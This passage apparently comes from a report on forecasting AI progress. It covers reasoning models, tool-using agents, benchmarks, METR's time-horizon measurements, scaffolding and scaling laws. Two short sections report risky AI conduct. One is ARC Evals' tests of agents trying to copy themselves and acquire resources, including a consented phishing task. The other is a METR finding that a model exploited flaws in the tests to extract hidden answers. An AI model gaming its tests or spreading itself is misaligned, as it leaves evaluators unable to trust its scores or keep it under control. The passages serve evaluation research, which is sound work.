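Developers can also train a second network, called a verifier, to judge solutions. GPT-3 solved 33% of GSM-8K after training on similar problems, and 55% when a verifier picked the best of many solutions. A verifier trained only on final answers can reward a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, so Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they had a model related to GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The step-by-step verifier picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers and 70% for a majority vote.

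A model could therefore solve problems much better with a good verifier to judge its solutions, and people could train such a verifier. But the approach was expensive, and each verifier covered only the kind of problem in its labeled training data.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, having used reinforcement learning to favor chains of thought that led to good results. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 learned to break down hard steps, notice mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 74%. Sampling and verifiers still improved o1's score. A vote over 64 attempts raised it to 83%, and a trained scorer choosing among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

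OpenAI gave few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded an experimental model, R1-Zero, only for getting the final answer right and putting it in the required format. During training, the model's solutions grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps, though nobody had shown it how to check its work. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried step-by-step verifiers and a form of tree search but couldn't get either to work well at scale.

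This training explains how models could become better at self-correction after the failures of 2023. Correct answers had leaked into some of the earlier experiments, but developers can legitimately use correct answers in training, where they know them. Once the model has learned which habits lead to right answers, it can apply those habits to new problems without the answer key. Developers can also reward correction directly, as in SCoRe, which *AhaPro* (2026) describes as training self-correction through reinforcement learning over several turns.

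People who took the prompting gains of 2022 and 2023 as a sign of unused ability were largely right. A short instruction had brought out a weak form of a skill that further training then made much stronger, and a forecast based only on GPT-4's first answers would have missed this. But that training depends on answers that a program can score, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming and scarce in many other kinds of work. Fast progress on contest problems was therefore weaker evidence about tasks such as legal advice or management.

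### Self-correction and prompts since 2025

Researchers still find self-correction without feedback unreliable in many models. *AhaPro*'s review of the field reports that such models may change correct answers to wrong ones, and that pointing out where an error lies can help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) studied small language models, including ones trained to reason, and found that beyond some point, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy. Harder questions probably lead to longer attempts, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. Results from small models are also a poor guide to how the largest ones behave.

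*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction consistently reaches stable performance across a range of tasks, as the model becomes less uncertain. A stable answer may still be wrong, because a model can also become confident in a mistake.

Elaborate prompts have lost much of their value. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), solved examples taken from a benchmark significantly lowered the scores of models trained to reason. The most advanced model scored lower even with examples it had written itself than with no examples. Asking such models to think step by step still helped, but only marginally. The examples probably hurt performance because they pull a model toward a particular style and format when it already has a better way of working. Researchers who still use prompts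 from 2022 as a baseline may therefore underestimate current models and overrate the new methods they test.

It is also hard to measure what written steps now add, because models often reason without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, the model was free to write out its reasoning in the supposedly direct answer.

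Ariel and colleagues tested 36 models. The most accurate, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, scored only 2.7 points higher with a chain-of-thought prompt than when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer directly. Written steps still help a strong model a great deal, though users no longer have to ask for them.

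## Tool calls and agents tested on longer tasks

A model that writes out its reasoning still can't open a website or reliably do a long sum, but other software can do both. In 2022 and 2023 researchers connected language models to search engines, calculators and code interpreters, and ran them in loops so they could carry out whole tasks. When tested as an agent, GPT-4 did much worse than it had on the exams.

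### What happens in a tool call

A language model produces only text, so a surrounding program has to carry out its tool calls. When a tool call consists of code, the program recognizes it, runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and the model continues from there. In an example from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to work out a fast-food chain's total sales of food, not counting drinks, from a spreadsheet. It first wrote Python code to load the file, then code to add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, leaving out soda. Python did the addition, and GPT-4 gave the correct total, $89,706.00.

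Luyu Gao and colleagues measured how much this division of labor helps in *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models. Their prompts showed math problems solved in Python, so the model answered each new problem with a program, which a computer ran. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, solved 72.0% of the GSM-8K problems this way and 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. When the team put much larger numbers into the problems, the chain-of-thought score fell to 23.1% and the program score only to 61.2%. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder but leave the reasoning unchanged, so most of the additional errors must have been in calculation. GPT-4's failures at long multiplication in Dziri and colleagues' experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with a calculator.

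### Learning when to use a tool

Gao and colleagues decided in advance that the model should use Python. In *Toolformer* (2023), Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model to choose for itself when to call a tool. They started with GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters, and prompted it to insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, such as a calculation just before a percentage. Software ran each call. The team kept a call only if seeing its result made the model better at predicting the words that followed:

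L(without the result) − L(with the result) ≥ τ

*L* is the model's prediction error on the following tokens, and *τ* is a margin that the researchers set. They then trained GPT-J further on the text with the useful calls left in, without anyone having labeled where a calculator would help. Toolformer scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of simple math word problems, compared with 7.5% for plain GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is some 25 times larger. But Toolformer could not feed the result of one tool into another, or read some search results and then search again.

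In ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes a thought and then an action, the program returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer. To find out which of two magazines is older, for example, the model might look up one founding date, note that it still needs the other, and search again. In a simulated household, the model completed 71% of tasks with the best ReAct prompt, compared with 45% with a prompt that included actions but no written thoughts.

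On HotpotQA's questions about Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly worse than the 29.4% for a chain of thought without search. Among the failures examined, made-up facts caused 56% of those by chain of thought and none of those by ReAct. ReAct failed more often because of bad reasoning, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, or because a search returned nothing useful. A combination of the two methods scored 35.1%.

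### AutoGPT and Voyager

AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, put GPT-4 in a similar loop and gave it a goal, such as doing market research, instead of a question. The program prompted GPT-4 to divide the work into subtasks and gave it web search, files and a store of notes. Little of this was new to researchers, but anyone with access to GPT-4 could run it, and it persuaded many people that AI workers were close. In practice, AutoGPT often repeated steps that had already failed, drifted into side tasks or never finished.

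Guanzhi Wang and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4 with *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote a program to achieve it and revised the program in response to error messages and reports from the game. Voyager saved each program that worked in a library, so it could build on earlier skills even though the model's parameters never changed. In 160 rounds it found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other agents, and it made its first wooden tools about 15 times faster than AutoGPT. With GPT-3.5 writing the programs, it found less than a fifth as many items.

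Minecraft suits this kind of agent unusually well. The game returns the exact result of each action, a failed attempt does little harm, and people have written a great deal about how to play it. Most office work lacks at least the first two advantages.

### Errands and repairs

Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked on AutoGPT, wrote 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. One of the easier ones asks how many patients a US government website lists as enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks who in the smaller-looking astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was. Each question has one short answer, which is unlikely to be stated directly in training data.

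People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) got 15% right, even though a person had picked suitable plugins for each question. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) breaks the scores down by difficulty. GPT-4 with plugins got 30% of the easiest group right, 10% of the middle group and none of the hardest, on which people scored 87%. AutoGPT averaged 5%, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with no tools, and did worse than it on the middle group.

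WebArena, by Shuyan Zhou and colleagues (2023), tests whether an agent can both find information on a website and carry out tasks there. The team built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a tool for managing a site's content, and wrote 812 tasks for them. The best GPT-4 agent completed 10.59% of the tasks according to *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, and 14.41% according to the final version of the WebArena paper. People completed 78%.

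Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. Human developers had already fixed all of the problems, while the best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed 1.96%. The models in that study wrote their changes in one go and couldn't run the code, so the score is weak evidence of what a good agent could have done in 2023.

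| Test | People | Best result in the original 2023 study | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 92% | 15%, GPT-4 with plugins | 64.8%, Claude Opus 4 (October 2025) |
| WebArena | 78% | 14%, GPT-4 | 58%, OpenAI's computer-using agent (January 2025) |
| SWE-bench | Developers had fixed all the problems | 2%, Claude 2 | 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |

The later results are not strictly comparable with those of 2023. The GAIA figure, from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), covers 165 questions whose answers are public, and the SWE-bench figure covers 500 problems that engineers checked for clarity and fairness. These differences probably explain only a small part of such large gains. All three later results are at least a year old, and the best models have improved a lot since.

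### Twelve tasks from ARC Evals

ARC Evals, a research group that later became the nonprofit METR, wanted to know whether an agent could earn money, obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines without human help. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a set of files. Others included finding a vote count on Wikipedia, which most people could do, and setting up a language model on a rented server, which takes a specialist.

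The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not overcome difficulties along the way. In one test, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a student's Harvard login with a phishing email. The student had consented, and researchers intercepted the messages. The agent gave the background research to a copy of itself but didn't mention that the student attended Harvard. The copy researched someone else with the same name, and the agent tailored its email to that person.

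Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to spread on their own. They declined to extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, and expected that even further training not aimed at these tasks could make existing models much better agents. Later gains on GAIA and SWE-bench support their view.

### Why the same model passed exams and failed chores

On MMLU, people without specialist training score 34.5%, far below GPT-4's 86.4%. On GAIA, people outscore GPT-4 by an even wider margin. Mialon and colleagues thought that AGI depends on being as robust as an average person on simple questions like GAIA's. They also thought researchers should stop looking for tasks that people find ever harder, which would mean that the exams had tested the wrong kind of difficulty.

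An exam question contains most of the facts the candidate needs, and the task ends with the answer. A medium-difficulty GAIA question takes roughly five to ten steps, and opening the wrong page at the second step can make the later steps useless. People notice that a page is wrong and go back, but the experiments on self-correction found that GPT-4 was poor at noticing its own errors. This weakness hurt its results far more on tasks with a chain of actions than on multiple-choice questions.

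Part of the gap came from the tools. Web designers build sites for people who can see the page and use a mouse, and the text-based browsers of 2023 handled those sites badly. In one run, an ARC Evals researcher had to step in because of a bug in the browsing tool. Anyone who expected human-level AI soon could reasonably treat such failures as engineering problems that better tools and more training would fix. Still, the low scores are strong evidence against the claim that GPT-4 was already close to replacing office workers.

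### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and each benchmark becomes useless once models approach 100%. After comparing several agent designs in 2024, METR looked for a measure in units of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied an idea close to Ngo's t-AGI, which grades a system by how long people need to do the tasks it can complete.

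They first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who made more than 800 attempts at tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The 170 tasks ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a certain type of file takes three seconds, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. A task's length *t* is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

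Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the team counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve for the agent's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives each agent a slope *β*, which describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a time horizon *h*, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of *β*. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is four minutes, the agent should complete 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks. The real curves are similar, since agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon.

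A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

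METR first estimated the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and now estimates it at 3.5, with a range of 1.6 to 6.9. GAIA's questions take people between 6 and 17 minutes, so GPT-4's failures there are roughly what METR's estimates would predict, although METR's tasks are mostly about software. Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had failed, as AutoGPT often did, and in eight it gave up too early. OpenAI's o1, released about a year later, repeated failed actions in only two of 32 failed runs but gave up too early in 16, though the tasks it failed were generally harder.

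### The trend and its revisions

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days in the published fit) since 2019, when GPT-2 managed tasks that take a person two seconds. If that continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon by a similar factor and so has little effect on the doubling time.

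METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for the newest models rose. The estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. For the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old figures for the earliest models.

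| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was much too low. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

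METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and also found that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from the 110 minutes that METR first measured for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it would have reached only about 12 hours by November 2026.

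### How far to trust the horizons

Human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest, and Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on which people METR times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new hire does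 in a day than to what an experienced employee does.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon is near the bottom of this range, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 probably reflects how little difficulty increases within it. But growth continued past 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from one hour to more than five in nine months, a doubling time of a little under four months.

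Cheating can also distort the results. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ widely. It also reports that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. The length of the tasks that models can handle in real jobs is disputed. *The Most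 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that it is far shorter than METR's trend implies.

METR tried to test judgment directly in its November update. One task was to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although ratings had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend, so the 3.6-month doubling can't be used to predict when models will design good research. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, while it may take months to find out whether a research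 plan is good.

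## How much scaffolding adds compared with more training

AI agents in 2023 often failed because of the software around the model, such as a clumsy text browser or a loop that let the model repeat the same action. If better software could bring out much more of a model's ability, AI could improve without another large training run, and tests at a model's release would understate what it could soon do. A forecaster who counted only training compute would then predict too late a date for human-level AI.

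### The "unhobbling" argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of this argument in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he compared early language models to a person who must answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Chain-of-thought prompting had removed that handicap, but in his view models still had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and had no information about the company they were supposed to be helping. He called the removal of such handicaps "unhobbling" and expected it to turn chatbots into something like remote co-workers by 2027.

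Aschenbrenner put particular weight on longer thinking. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be like months of work. He cited a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which using about 16 times as much compute during play improved results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. At a similar rate, a language model that could use 10,000 times as many tokens would gain about as much as from 1,000 times more training. He thought a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their errors. Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained in roughly this way.

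Aschenbrenner counted prompting, scaffolding and post-training as "unhobbling". Anyone with access to a model can write prompts and scaffolds for it, but usually only its developer can do full post-training. He conceded that unhobbling was the hardest part of progress to quantify, and that it might stop at expert chatbots. For numbers he relied on two studies, whose results seem at first to conflict.

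### Converting gains into training compute

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a math benchmark are worth more than ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score once someone has enhanced it, for example with a tool or a better prompt. If an unenhanced model would need training compute *C′* to reach the same score, then

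compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, the small model that Meta trained to call tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of math, facts and dates. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, so on those benchmarks the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Teaching the model to use them took only around 10¹⁹ FLOP. On question answering, the tools were worth more than a 7-fold increase, but on translation they added nothing, even though the model had a translation tool.

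| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the usual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Over 20 on math, facts and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM-8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent that searches and tests its code | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 |
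| Post-training with human feedback | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | 1 |

Epoch AI, which took part in the study, gives the typical gain as a factor of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results instead of running experiments. Most of the estimates are lower bounds, but some are probably too high, including the one for chain of thought. That estimate is based on a comparison in which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters used chain of thought and beat a 540-billion-parameter model that didn't. Google had trained the larger model on too little text for its size, so a better-trained one would have been harder to beat. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains with newer models.

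A huge gain may also mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark. Using one fitted curve, the team estimated a gain of 1.2 million for a specialized math model, but they thought some of their estimates were implausibly high. The measure doesn't work for many agents, because a bare model can't browse the web however much compute goes into training it. The study was therefore least informative about agents, which were central to forecasts like Aschenbrenner's.

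Davidson and colleagues had no evidence that the gains from different methods multiply, and they suspected diminishing returns, though their own figure of 3,900 for human feedback comes from multiplying gains of 30 and 130 for two stages of training. If the gains did multiply, tool use, chain of thought and a verifier would together be equivalent to nearly 5,000 times the training compute (20 × 9 × 26). The combined gain was much smaller for the programming model AlphaCode. Its developers added six methods one after another. Three did not raise the score, and all six together were equivalent to about six times the training compute.

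### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published a more direct test that varied the post-training and the scaffold separately. It used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service and answering some of GAIA's questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

With a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time with the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, had GPT-4 propose eight actions at each step, and carried out the one the reward model scored highest. Together, these changes raised the success rate only to 38%, and the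 increase was not statistically significant.

The uncertainty around those eight points includes zero, so it probably also includes a gain of about 16. Still, METR had worked hard on the scaffold, and OpenAI seems to have gained as much by updating the model. Aschenbrenner reports that the March 2023 GPT-4 scored about 20% on these tasks, so the version released three months later was about ten points better. Elaborate scaffolds could even lower scores. AutoGPT and a popular version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

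The experiment may exaggerate the effect of post-training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may also understate what outsiders could add with full access to GPT-4, since METR could train it only through OpenAI's restricted service. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

Post-training thus raised GPT-4's success as an agent about sixfold, although it barely changed the model's average on multiple-choice exams. The exam prompts included solved questions, so the base model could answer with a letter by continuing the pattern. OpenAI did not compare the two models on written questions, because its way of collecting those answers favored a model that could follow instructions.

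An agent has to follow instructions at every step, so small lapses add up, as in LeCun's argument about compounding errors. METR did not test this explanation, but it would account for a large gain on agent tasks without any gain in knowledge.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured gains from different starting points. Davidson and colleagues mostly measured the gain over a plain model, and they counted post-training as an enhancement. METR's extra eight points came from giving a better scaffold to a model that already had post-training, a working loop and Python. The first step from no scaffold to a simple one can be much larger. Aschenbrenner cites a rise on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, from about 2% for GPT-4 in the original test, where models could not run code, to between 14% and 23% with Devin, a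 commercial coding agent.

The studies roughly agree where they overlap. METR found that OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. On that rough estimate, the post-training gave a compute-equivalent gain of about ten, which is within the range of 5 to 30.

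Aschenbrenner was therefore right that trained models had much unused ability, but METR's results suggest that developers were better able than outsiders to draw it out. The effect on timing also depends on whether developers keep finding new methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a single tenfold gain equals about two years of growth, after which progress returns to its earlier pace.

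### Scaffolds for models trained as agents

Reasoning models are trained to do some of what this scaffolding did. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that they improved about as much as earlier models would have with ten times the training compute. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much, while the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to training compute. Results for two Claude models suggest that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. Reasoning models did no better on roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked, and the gains were largest in fields such as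 mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from.

Specialized scaffolds made a large difference at first. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, their advantage on SWE-bench peaked in late 2024, when the best ones raised the success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a simple loop. A new model in a simple loop did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to bring out its ability and 62.2% with a lot. Developers could tune scaffolds to this public benchmark, which may be why the gains were much larger than METR's.

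The gap narrowed in the Institute's later tests, though the Institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, and found little advantage for the companies' programs on METR's tasks. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop 50.7% of the time. GPT-5 did better in Codex only 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

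Some users had credited these programs with much of the recent improvement. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude Code and Codex improved real-world ability more than better models did. METR's comparison is good evidence against this for tasks that an agent does alone. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, in which a person often checks the work and redirects the program, and METR acknowledges that people mostly use both products that way.

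Leaderboards allow a broader comparison, since some models appear in several scaffolds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability came from the model and how much from the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, 35 entries had enough overlap between models and scaffolds to separate their effects. Among these, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for the rest, though the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line and had much more overlap, the model accounted for 88% and the scaffold for 8%.

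These percentages can't be read as shares of progress. The SWE-bench entries span three years of rapidly improving models, and any training that made a model a better agent counts toward the model. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either. For someone using a particular model, the scaffold can matter a lot. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points, so chance and unrecorded changes explain only part of the gap.

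The scaffold's importance also varies by task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on a test of browsing live websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain. A poor scaffold can hold back even a very strong model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep only its own notes.

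Tests can also understate a model's ability simply by stopping it too soon. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On Terminal-Bench, scores kept rising even at ten times the limit that public tests usually report. Epoch AI likewise saw scores on SWE-bench Verified rise significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together. Some of the gain between two published scores may therefore come from a more generous test.

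## Extrapolating from training compute and test scores

Many forecasters started from the amount of compute used to train a model. Developers had found a simple formula that relates this compute to the model's prediction error. If compute kept growing and ability kept growing with it, a forecaster could estimate when models would match people. The formula has held up well, but nobody has found an equally good one for predicting abilities.

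### How scaling laws work

A model's prediction error, or loss, depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after the first three words, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a long text, also known as log-perplexity.

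A scaling law relates this loss to training compute. OpenAI used the following one for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

*C* is training compute, and researchers find *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the curve to smaller models. The first term is the reducible error. Because *b* is negative, this error shrinks as compute grows, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^b. *c* is the error that no amount of compute removes, since even a perfect model couldn't always predict which word a writer will choose next. The table shows an invented example in which *b* is −0.1, *c* is 1 and the smallest model has a reducible error of 1.

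| Training compute | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 21% of the remaining reducible error, so halving that error takes a thousandfold increase. Progress stays steady only as long as compute keeps multiplying.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues established such laws for language models in 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they found that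 parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Their model Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times as large that was trained with about the same compute on much less text. A scaling law therefore holds only for a given way of training, and a better way achieves lower loss with the same compute.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

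GPT-4's training run was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to predict its outcome from smaller models. The company fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the run began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

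OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write a working program for the Python problems in HumanEval, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used a similar curve:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, *E* is an average over problems, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It shows the third-easiest group in full, and the prediction for that group was very accurate. The predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

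This method works only on problems that every smaller model solves at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. So it can't be used on tasks that small models never solve, which matter most for forecasting human-level ability.

OpenAI conceded that some abilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was sensible despite a misleading outcome, such as a good bet that lost. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

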